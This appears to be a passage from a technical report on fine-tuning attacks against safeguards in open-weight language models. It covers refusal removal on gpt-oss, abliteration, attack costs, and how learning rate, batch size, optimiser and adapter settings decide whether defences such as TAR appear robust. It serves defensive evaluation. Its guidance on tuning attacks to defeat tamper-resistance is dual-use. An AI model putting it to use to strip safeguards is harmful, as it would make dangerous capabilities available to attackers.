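The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert baseline of 20%. It still scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols, even though the synthetic data targeted that skill. In four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned models did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

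Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Others have since removed refusals for a few dollars. The specialist training, which needed most of the expertise, seems to have added less.

In cybersecurity, the gain was even smaller. They trained the model in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string) and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. Its score on these rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

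The original model never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. In 74% of its attempts, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse, and browsing helped it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as poor time management and giving up on good approaches. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next actions each added no more than four percentage points.

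They also considered an attacker who simply tries again. To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, they fitted the curve

success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. The fit gave 367 attempts for a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could afford that many, but one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. This is compute the attacker spends after training, and no limit on training touches it.

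According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help they would not otherwise get in creating known threats.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, all for changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six it considered most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for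 its own purposes and then publishes the weights.

### How far the OpenAI study reaches

The study is good evidence that a skilled team could not make this model much more dangerous with further reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to restore knowledge that a developer has filtered out. OpenAI had filtered hazardous texts from the pre-training data and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues did not put the filtered documents back, and they list this among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

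Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut the biology data in the same way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. But the two models would also perform alike if halving gpt-oss's biology data had removed almost nothing important, leaving little to restore. Either way, the comparison does not show how much work it would take to undo a thorough filter.

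Compute would probably not be the main obstacle on a small model. Under the assumptions above, one pass through 200 million tokens on an 8-billion-weight model costs about $380. An attacker might need many passes, and would first have to find texts that the developer had worked to exclude and pick out the accurate ones.

Wallace and colleagues probably understated what the other open-weight models could do, because they did not fine-tune them. o3 is also no longer near the frontier. Digital Trends reported that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came close behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several benchmarks in July 2026. The finding that a 2025 model remained below o3 after fine-tuning therefore can't be applied to a model that starts far above o3.

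### Why step counts mislead

Defenders often report that their method raises the number of steps an attacker needs. Whether that matters depends on the price of a step, which is

6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per example

operations. For 8 billion weights, a batch of 8 and 500 tokens per example, this comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁴, or about two seconds and three-quarters of a cent on the chip above. A defence that lengthened recovery from 100 steps to 3,000 would raise the attacker's bill from about 76 cents to $23, and the wait from three minutes to an hour and a half. A thirtyfold increase looks impressive on a chart but would hardly trouble anyone who can rent a GPU.

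Zloczower and colleagues cite a similar warning from research on attacks against image classifiers, where Carlini and colleagues saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. An attacker who holds the weights also chooses the training budget after the defender has finished. When Zloczower and colleagues kept training, models with added defences became more harmful in every run, though not always to the same degree as models without them.

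Larger models cost more to fine-tune. The same 3,000 steps would cost about $2,300 on a model that applies a hundred times as many weights to each token, and the attacker would need many chips at once to hold the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk of fine-tuning the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

A hosted service can enforce a limit on training steps or examples, but the limit is hard to set. Honest customers may need thousands of examples, as Baseten's did for clinical notes, while a hundred harmful ones can be enough to remove refusals. The service's prices won't deter anybody. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, both harmless datasets. The log showed that OpenAI ran a safety evaluation as part of the job, and a check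 of that kind seems a more promising obstacle than the price.

### Costs outside the training run

Even an accurate figure for compute leaves out much of what an attack requires.

Data can cost more than training, as it did for Burzyński and colleagues. Data for removing refusals is inexpensive, and Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to collect harmful examples, because the safety-trained model can be prompted to write them. Data for a dangerous capability can be harder to obtain. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

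Published prices usually cover only the run that worked, but an attacker also has to pay for the failed runs before it. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each attack. Forty attempts at the run with 1,350 examples would cost about $51, compared with $1.28 for a single attempt.

The attacker also has to find out whether an attempt worked. Zloczower and colleagues scored 1,000 answers at each of 21 checkpoints in 84 runs, about 1.8 million in total. An attacker who only wants the model to comply can check that with a few prompts, but one who wants correct advice on biology has to recognise it, and anyone with the expertise to do that needs the model less. To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI relied on specialists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience, twelve of whom answered the questions to provide the expert baseline.

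Expertise used to be another barrier, at least for refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that removing a model's safeguards was once a job for a senior data scientist but is now possible for anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop. Most people who use an altered model never alter one themselves. The developer of one free tool reported 3,500 models and 13 million downloads, or about 3,700 downloads per model. Tse and colleagues also describe a skilled team removing the safeguards once and ordinary users downloading the result.

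### Edits made without training

That free tool uses abliteration, which takes no gradient steps, so a limit on training steps does not apply to it. Rosati and colleagues count steps only after any preprocessing, and say that anyone who wants to guarantee a minimum amount of compute has to state the compute used for preprocessing separately. If an edit has already brought the loss below the threshold, the remaining recovery time is zero.

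Such edits still take time and trials. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) ran 100 trials in each search and chose the edit that left the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts without changing the model's first-token probabilities too much. It then tested the chosen edits on 972 other harmful prompts, because an edit that succeeds on the development set may do worse elsewhere. Some edits left the model refusing at least as often as before. According to the paper's full title, refusal removal is "not uniformly" harder on newer models than on their predecessors.

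The search can still be quick. The developer of the free tool told the Financial Times, in the report The Irish Times carried, that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A provider can rule out such edits by keeping the weights on its own servers. If anyone can download the model, a defence that only slows gradient descent does not prevent such edits.

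## How learning rate, optimiser and batch size change the measured strength of an attack

Developers usually support a defence against fine-tuning by running an attack and showing that the safeguard held. But a badly tuned attack on a weak model can give the same result as a well-tuned attack on a robust one. Whether a failed attack is evidence of robustness therefore depends on how well the tester chose the learning rate, optimiser and batch size.

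Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured the effect of the learning rate on attacks against ten published defences, most of them unlearning methods. They tried to restore each model's knowledge of hazardous biology by full fine-tuning on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of that knowledge, and scored the model on 255 others. Each run used batches of 6 and lasted at most three epochs, or 510 steps. It stopped early if accuracy passed 60% or the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a doubling means the attack has badly damaged the model.

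The table shows the number of steps at each learning rate, averaged over three seeds. Average accuracy appears in brackets where it ended below 60%. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
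| RMU | 26% | 510 (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| SimNPO | 34% | 510 (50%) | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 510 (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 (44%) | 223 (57%) | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered data) | 41% | – | – | – | 510 (48%) | 126 |

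TAR (tamper attack resistance), a defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, as RepNoise does, and then trains the model to keep that safeguard under simulated attacks. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 510 steps of fine-tuning raise accuracy only from 29.0% to 30.7%, but at 3×10⁻⁵ accuracy passes 60% after about 66 steps. Seven of the nine defences that Rosati and colleagues tested at 10⁻⁶ withstood the whole run, but none lasted beyond 126 steps at 3×10⁻⁵. They did not test Deep Ignorance below 10⁻⁵, because even its unfiltered counterpart needs at least that rate to learn.

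At every learning rate from 5×10⁻⁶ upwards, the attack needed three to seven times as many steps on the TAR model as on the undefended one. But 66 steps of 6 questions is fewer than 400 questions, so the extra work is tiny.

The 60% target is also higher than the undefended model's starting score of 48%, so reaching it takes more than restoring what the defence removed. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model reached 60% after 10 steps, or 60 questions. That is too few to teach much biology, so part of the gain probably comes from adapting to the test's format.

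The learning rate also affects how many steps an attack on refusals needs. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with no added defence, on harmful questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset. The model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and 40 steps at 3×10⁻⁵.

### Attacks that are too slow or too unstable

Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the number of steps times the learning rate gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. The TAR model recovered after 126, 76 and 66 steps at the three middle rates, which gives products of 6.3, 6.1 and 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. The run at 10⁻⁶ could move a weight by at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ in 510 steps, and moved it less in practice because the schedule lowered the rate during training, so the run probably ended too early.

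Distance doesn't explain every row. RepNoise recovered after a product of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but not after 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ at 10⁻⁶. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at all below about 10⁻⁶, so some attacks at that rate may be too weak however long they run.

An attack can also fail because its learning rate rises too quickly at the start. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR, whose developers had reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The first gradients on the TAR model were extremely large, the loss spiked, and some attacks never recovered. One of the developers' own attacks had raised the learning rate from zero over 30 steps (warm-up) and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate gradually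 along a cosine curve. With the same data, optimiser, peak rate and batch size, the attack now succeeded consistently. TAR's apparent strength against this attack came from instability in the first few steps, which an attacker can easily avoid.

They also found large differences between runs that differed only in their random seed. They repeated three of the developers' attacks on TAR five times each. The developers had reported two of these as complete failures and one as a partial success, at about 45% accuracy. For each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy. The published results on RepNoise came from code that never shuffled the training data, so each attack ran the same way every time. With shuffling, the best of five runs at the two higher learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as one produced by attacking the undefended model.

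An attacker needs only one successful run, so the average over seeds is the wrong summary for a security claim. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.3, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

### Learning rate and adapter rank

The attacks in the table trained all the weights. In attacks that train a low-rank adapter, the factor 1/r in the adapter formula largely keeps the best learning rate from depending on the rank r at the start of training. If the best rate did depend on the rank, a tester who used one rate for all ranks would confuse the effect of the rate with the effect of the rank.

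Write bᵢ for column i of B and aᵢ for row i of A. The weight update is then

ΔW = (α/r)BA = α × (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r) / r

which is α times the average of r rank-1 pieces. The rows of A start from the same random distribution at every rank. On the first step, Adam moves each entry of B by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Every piece therefore has the same expected value after that step, and an average of 256 pieces has the same expected value as an average of 16. A higher rank makes the average steadier but not larger. Thinking Machines found that learning curves at different ranks started out so close together that its researchers suspected a bug in their code.

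The effect of rank on an adapter's first step depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the step contains the factor AᵀA/r². AᵀA is a sum of r terms and grows in proportion to r, so the step shrinks as 1/r, and a rank-256 adapter's first step would be one-sixteenth the size of a rank-16 adapter's.

Later in training, the best learning rate differs slightly between LoRA ranks. In Thinking Machines' sweeps, it changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and was somewhat lower at rank 1.

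Not all software uses the factor 1/r, and some initialises the adapter differently. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out what each choice does to the best rate. Let s be the factor in front of BA, and n the width of the layer. With a random A and a zero B, one training step changes the layer's output by an amount of order

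max(ηsr, η²srn)

If this is far below 1, the adapter hardly learns, and if it is far above 1, training becomes unstable. For wide layers the second term dominates, and setting it to 1 gives a learning rate proportional to 1/√(srn). The table shows the result for common choices of s and for the opposite initialisation, where B is random and A is zero.

| Random matrix | Factor s | Best rate proportional to | Effect of raising the rank from 16 to 256 |
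|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/√(nr) | Best rate falls to a quarter |
| A | 1/√r | 1/(√n × r^¼) | Best rate halves |
| A | 1/r | 1/√n | None |
| B | 1 | 1/n | None |

The theory assumes a single adapted layer, one training example and an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, but its predictions matched learning-rate sweeps on Llama-3.2-1B and on a range of image and reinforcement-learning tasks. The best learning rate with a random B was more than ten times lower than with a random A and s = 1/r. Two testers using different software could therefore attack the same model at the same rank and learning rate, and one could be far from the best setting.

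### The tenfold gap between adapters and full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines also found that the best learning rate for an adapter was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, regardless of the model's width. This ratio came from a formula fitted to learning-rate sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models. The ratio was also about ten in reinforcement learning.

The company suggests a learning-rate multiplier of around 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. Because the adapter's B matrix starts at zero, the adapter learns slowly at first, and a higher learning rate compensates. Many attacks are this short. For example, one pass through 1,350 examples in batches of 16 takes 85 steps.

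A tester who trains an adapter at a rate tuned for full fine-tuning is therefore using about a tenth of the best rate. In the relearning experiments, cutting the rate tenfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, made seven failed defences appear to succeed. Those were full fine-tuning runs, but adapters show the same sensitivity. When Rosati and colleagues trained adapters on an undefended gpt-oss-20b, the model reached the target score after 580 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and after 193 steps at 10⁻³.

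There is no good explanation for why the best learning rate for an adapter is a constant multiple of the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' own attempt to derive the ratio gives the model's width divided by 2α, which at α = 32 is 32 for a width of 2,048 and 128 for a width of 8,192. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, the best rate falls with width n as 1/n for full fine-tuning but only as 1/√n for the usual adapter, so the ratio should double between those two widths. The blog post *LoRA Training Dynamics* also calls the result very mysterious, because a rank-1 adapter is a far smaller part of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix than of a 2,048 by 2,048 one, yet the multiplier is the same.

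The documentation for Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service recommends a learning rate 20 to 100 times higher for adapters than for full fine-tuning, depending on model size. This is closer to the derived formula than to the company's own measurements, which gave a factor of ten. Those measurements come from two model families and one main dataset, so ten is a sensible place to start a sweep, but the sweep is still necessary.

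### What the optimiser changes

An adapter trained with Adam has four settings that affect how fast it learns: α, the scale of the random starting values in A, and separate learning rates for A and B. Only two combinations of them matter. For any positive numbers p and q, the following change leaves training exactly as it was, apart from a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero:

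- α becomes α/(pq)
- the starting scale of A becomes p times as large
- the learning rate for A becomes p times as large
- the learning rate for B becomes q times as large

Suppose a LoRA attack is changed so that A's initial values and learning rate are multiplied by p, B's learning rate is multiplied by q, and α is divided by pq. Adam's steps scale with the learning rate and not with the size of the gradient, so A is p times as large as before at every step, and B is q times as large. Their product is pq times as large, and the smaller α cancels this. For example, halving α and doubling B's learning rate gives an identical attack, so a sweep that varies both can test the same attack twice under different labels.

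Two combinations of these settings matter. The product α × (starting scale of A) × (learning rate for B) sets how fast the model changes at the start. The starting scale of A divided by its learning rate gives the number of steps Adam needs to change A substantially. In a matrix of width 4,096, the entries of A usually start at around 1/64, or 0.016, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ Adam needs about 150 steps to move an entry that far. In an attack of 85 steps, A would stay close to its random starting values, and the attack would work almost entirely through B.

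These rules hold for Adam, and changing the optimiser requires a new sweep of learning rates. Rosati and colleagues repeated their relearning attack on the model defended with ELM, using three optimisers that take account of the shape of the loss or of the weight matrices. The model passed 60% accuracy after an average of 36 steps with Sophia at a rate of 5×10⁻⁶, and after 60 steps with AdaHessian at 3×10⁻⁶. Muon, which evens out the strength of an update's directions, took 316 steps at 5×10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, Adam had needed about 25 steps, but Muon had reached only 29% accuracy after 765, so a tester who tried only that rate would have concluded that ELM resists Muon.

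### Batch size changes the steps or the data

Batch size is harder to test fairly than learning rate, because a larger batch means fewer steps if the tester fixes the number of examples, or more data if the tester fixes the number of steps. The table shows both cases for a dataset of 1,350 examples, the size Hossain and colleagues used for their attacks.

| Batch size | Steps in one pass through the data | Examples processed in 85 steps | Passes through the data in 85 steps |
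|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 340 | A quarter |
| 16 | 85 | 1,350 | One |
| 64 | 22 | About 5,300 | Nearly four |

With one pass through the data and the same learning rate, an attack with batches of 64 takes 22 steps, while one with batches of 4 takes 338. The weights can move only about a fifteenth as far with the larger batches, so the model will probably look more robust. If both attacks run for 85 steps instead, the one with batches of 64 sees every example nearly four times and uses about 16 times as much computation, while the one with batches of 4 never sees most of the examples. Neither comparison isolates the effect of batch size, so a tester has to state which one was run and, preferably, tune the learning rate separately for each batch size.

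The gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates when a larger batch stops being useful. Let g be the gradient over the whole dataset and V the total variance of the single-example gradients around it. The gradient of a batch of B examples has a variance of about V/B. This noise is as large as the signal, |g|², when

B = V / |g|²

Suppose V is 400 and |g|² is 10, so the noise scale is 40. At a batch size of 4, the noise is ten times as large as the signal, and doubling the batch makes each step much more accurate. At a batch size of 400, the noise is a tenth of the signal, so doubling the batch doubles the compute per step but makes the step only slightly more accurate.

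Two common rules adjust the learning rate when the batch size B changes. The linear rule, which comes from plain gradient descent, scales the rate in proportion to B. Four steps on batches of 16 at rate η have nearly the same effect as one step on a batch of 64 at rate 4η, as long as the gradient barely changes between steps. The square-root rule suits Adam better. While noise dominates, the typical size of a batch's gradient falls as 1/√B. Adam divides by that size, so the useful part of each step grows as √B. The number of steps per epoch falls as 1/B, so the useful movement per epoch falls as 1/√B. Raising the rate in proportion to √B offsets this loss.

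If η is the best learning rate at a batch size of 16, the linear rule gives η/4 at a batch size of 4 and 4η at 64, while the square-root rule gives η/2 and 2η. The rules differ by a factor of two at both sizes, and both stop working once the batch is larger than the noise scale, because there is little noise left to average away.

Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a common setting halves the weight of old gradients every 693 steps. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, propose keeping that half-life fixed in tokens instead of steps, so reducing the batch size from 16 to 4 would lengthen it to about 2,800 steps. With this adjustment they trained models stably at batch sizes down to one. Training with small batches was also less sensitive to the other settings, which would help a tester who can do only a few runs. The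 adjustment should matter little for an attack of 85 or 338 steps, because the run ends before even the shorter half-life has passed.

### How batch size distorted comparisons between adapters

The best evidence of how much batch size can distort results comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning. PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA that start the adapter from opposite parts of the original weight matrix, PiSSA from the strongest singular directions and MiLoRA from the weakest. Yet each showed gains over plain LoRA in its own paper, on what seemed to be the same tests. *Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) traced the contradiction to the batch size.

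Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with rank-128 adapters on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, and tested it on school mathematics problems. Each run made one pass through the data. At each of nine batch sizes they tuned the learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 3×10⁻³, and they averaged results over three seeds. Of two LoRA variants, PiSSA was better at large batch sizes and MiLoRA at small ones, which matches the original tests, where MiLoRA's developers used smaller batches than PiSSA's. Plain LoRA at its best batch size beat both. Batch size changed final accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, even with the learning rate tuned for each size.

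Lee and Lee then varied three other quantities:

- **Rank.** The effect of batch size was much the same at ranks from 32 to 256.
- **Model size.** It was also much the same on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.
- **Data.** With between 25,000 and 200,000 examples, larger datasets tolerated larger batches without losing accuracy.

They conclude that a tester can find the best batch size on a small model with a low rank, as long as the dataset is full size, and then use it on a larger model. Two model sizes from one family are weak evidence that the best batch size carries over to larger models.

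Much of the effect of using more data probably comes from taking more training steps. At a batch size of 512, one pass through 25,000 examples takes 49 steps, and one pass through 200,000 takes 391. When Lee and Lee fixed the number of steps at 200, larger batches did better up to a point because they brought in more data. The best learning rate rose with batch size and then fell, so neither the linear nor the square-root scaling rule held across the whole range of batch sizes.

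Lee and Lee also offer a theoretical reason why data should matter more than rank. They imagine N examples with r random features each, labelled +1 or −1 at random, and a model that starts from zero and minimises squared error. The single-example gradients then have a total variance of r. The average of N such gradients has a squared length of about r/N, which varies by chance. Allowing for that variation, the expected noise scale is

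rN / (r − 2)

For 1,350 examples, the calculated noise scale is 1,800 at rank 8 and 1,394 at rank 64. For 100,000 examples, it is about 133,000 at rank 8 and 103,000 at rank 64. The noise scale grows in proportion to the number of examples, but rank has little effect on it once the rank is well above 2.

The lemma is weak support for the experiments. Its formula always gives a batch size larger than the whole dataset, so it can't be used to choose one. More importantly, the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn, and the gradient consists only of chance variation that shrinks as N grows. If the task had a real signal that added 0.64 to the squared length of the gradient at rank 64, the noise scale would be about 64 / (0.64 + 64/N). That is 93 for 1,350 examples and 100 for 100,000, so it would barely depend on the amount of data. The experimental finding holds without the lemma,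 for the simpler reason that small datasets give few steps.

### Are smaller batches always better?

Thinking Machines advises small batches. On 10,000 reasoning examples, both adapters and full fine-tuning reached their lowest loss at the smaller batch sizes. Adapters also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and raising the rank did not narrow the gap. The company suspects the gap arises because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. A tester who compared the two methods with a large batch could therefore blame the adapter's rank for a gap caused by the batch size.

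Lee and Lee dispute the general rule that smaller batches work better. In their experiments, accuracy stopped improving, and could fall, as the batch shrank below its best size. The pattern also appeared on Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma3-1B and a programming task, though the best size varied. The disagreement with Thinking Machines may come partly from dataset size, because Thinking Machines measured loss on a dataset a tenth of the size, and Lee and Lee found that smaller datasets favour smaller batches.

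*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on nine LoRA variants, searching mainly over the learning rate. The best rate differed between variants, but with tuned rates all of them finished within 1 to 2% of plain LoRA. Lee and Lee object that this study covered too few batch sizes to conclude that the learning rate matters more. The dispute matters little for testing safeguards, since both studies found that published improvements vanished when the researchers tuned the baseline properly. A claim that one defence outlasts another is weak for the same reason if it rests on a single attack setting.

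The learning-rate schedule also affects the measured strength of an attack. In Lee and Lee's runs, leaving out the warm-up made little difference, but replacing gradual decay with a constant rate lowered accuracy by about 5 points. On the TAR model, a longer warm-up combined with decay made an erratic attack reliable. A setting that hardly affects ordinary models can be decisive against a defence that makes the first steps unstable, so a tester can't rely on ordinary models to decide which settings to leave out of a sweep.

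### Small harmful datasets

None of these results on batch size came from attacks. The smallest dataset in Lee and Lee's study had 25,000 examples, nearly 20 times as many as Hossain and colleagues used and 250 times as many as an attack with 100 examples. A model also has to learn much less to stop refusing than to do mathematics. Batch size and learning rate should still need tuning together in an attack, but the best values will probably be different.

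There is some evidence that gradients on safety data are unusually consistent. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared the gradient from a single safety example with the gradient from a full batch on a Llama model, and concluded that one example was enough to find the main directions. If gradients on harmful examples are equally consistent, their noise scale is low and a large batch mostly repeats the same information. Small batches would then make a stronger attack for a given amount of data, because they allow more steps. But the paper compared the directions of the gradients, not their size, and it used examples of safe behaviour.

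In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Dolly dataset and measured the share of harmful requests the model answered without using a refusal phrase. The share was 16.0% with default settings. Better choices of learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before each step) cut it to 4.6%, while the score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Qwen2.5-3B, the share fell from 63.5% to 13.3%, though that model also answered fewer harmless requests.

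Fine-tuning on the same ten "absolutely obedient" examples, like those used against LoX, gave an attack success rate of 45.8% with default settings and 0% with tuned ones. The score for following instructions was 3.03 in both cases. Kim and colleagues were looking for the settings that did the least damage, whereas an attacker would search the same range for those that did the most.

Kim and colleagues attribute their result to how far the weights move. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while general ability declined only slowly. Small batches and high learning rates move the weights further and less steadily, so they can remove refusals almost by accident. On the TAR model, however, unstable training made attacks fail because it broke the model before the model learned anything. No single setting therefore gives the strongest attack on every model.

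Hossain and colleagues sampled each attack's learning rate evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. With forty trials, about 13 fall in each tenfold range, which is enough to find a rate that works unless the range of working rates is very narrow. They fixed the batch size at 16 for the attacks, though they varied it between 4 and 32 (4 and 16 for one of them) when tuning the two defences they examined most closely. Fixing the batch size may have made their attacks somewhat weaker than the best available.

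Tuning the batch size and learning rate costs little for a small harmful dataset. By the earlier estimate, one pass through 1,350 examples costs $1.28 on a model with 8 billion weights, whatever the batch size. Testing nine batch sizes with seven learning rates each would cost about $81, and running every combination with three seeds would cost about $240, not including the cost of scoring the answers. By contrast, each of Lee and Lee's curves took about 1,058 GPU-hours, which is why they recommend finding the batch size on a small model.

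## Comparing models of different sizes fairly

Tuning an attack on one model with 8 billion weights takes little compute, but a tester comparing that model with one of 70 billion cannot keep everything about the attack the same. An adapter of the same rank is a smaller share of the larger model, and a run of the same length takes more compute. Whether large models look easier or harder to alter can depend on which of these quantities the tester matches.

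### What "the same attack" can mean

A rank-r adapter on a d by d matrix trains 2rd parameters and full fine-tuning trains d², so the adapter trains a fraction 2r/d as many. At rank 16, this fraction is 1.56% for a width of 2,048 and 0.39% for a width of 8,192. The wider matrix would need rank 64 to reach 1.56%.

The table starts from a rank-16 attack that uses 1,350 examples of 500 tokens on a model with 1 billion weights and a width of 2,048. It shows what each way of matching requires on a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192.

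| What the tester matches | Attack on the smaller model | Attack on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Rank 16 (1.56% of a matrix) | Rank 16 (0.39%) |
| Share of parameters | Rank 16 (1.56%) | Rank 64 (1.56%) |
| Steps, in batches of 16 | 85 steps | 85 steps, at 70 times the compute |
| Tokens | 675,000 | 675,000, in a number of steps that depends on the batch size |
| Compute | 675,000 tokens | About 9,600 tokens, or 19 examples |
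| Fraction of pre-training compute, if both models saw the same amount of text | 675,000 tokens | 675,000 tokens |
| Fraction of pre-training compute, if the text grew in proportion to the weights | 675,000 tokens | 47 million tokens, or 94,500 examples |

Matching the adapter's share of the parameters is not clearly fairer than matching its rank. At rank 16, the adapter on the wider matrix trains 262,144 numbers, four times as many as the adapter on the narrower one, so it can store more. Cancelling one direction takes rank 1 at any width, so the same rank seems the better starting point for attacks on refusals. The share also varies a lot between real models at the same rank. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a rank-16 adapter accounted for 0.3% of the parameters of a 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and just under 2% of those of the half-billion-weight one.

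The last two rows follow from the compute formula. Pre-training N weights on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, and an attack that processes t tokens takes about 6Nt, so the attack uses t/T of the pre-training compute regardless of model size. The Pythia models, a family built for research on scale, were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so matching their attacks by token count also matches them by fraction of compute. Many developers train larger models on more text, in which case an equal fraction gives the attacker more data on the larger model.

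Larger models can look harder or easier to change depending on whether effort is measured in compute or in training examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied adversarial training as a defense against attacks that add text to a prompt, not against fine-tuning attacks. It measured compute as a fraction of pre-training compute. Larger models needed fewer examples but more total compute to become robust. Canale fitted power laws to the paper's data on Pythia models that classify emails as spam. To push attack success below 10%, a model ten times larger needed about four times the compute, but only 38% as many examples and 40% as large a fraction of its pre-training compute. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which may explain some of the trend.

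### When memory sets the batch size

A tester may be unable to train models of different sizes for the same number of steps because the larger model does not fit on the same hardware. Training has to hold in memory both the weights and the activations needed to compute the gradient. The memory for activations grows in proportion to the batch size, example length, model width and number of layers.

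On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 16 gigabytes and leaves 64 free. A model with 70 billion weights fits only if the tester rounds the weights to about 4 bits, which takes 35 gigabytes and leaves 45. If the larger model is twice as wide and has 80 layers instead of 32, it stores about five times as much per token. When a batch of 16 just fits with the smaller model, a batch of about 2 fits with the larger one.

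If the larger model is trained in batches of 2 and the smaller one in batches of 16, one pass through 1,350 examples takes 675 steps for the larger model and 85 for the smaller. The extra steps may make the larger model look easier to alter. Stopping both runs at 85 steps may make it look more robust, because it is trained on only 170 examples. Accumulating gradients over eight batches of 2 before each update avoids both errors. This gives nearly the same update as one batch of 16, and takes more time but little extra memory.

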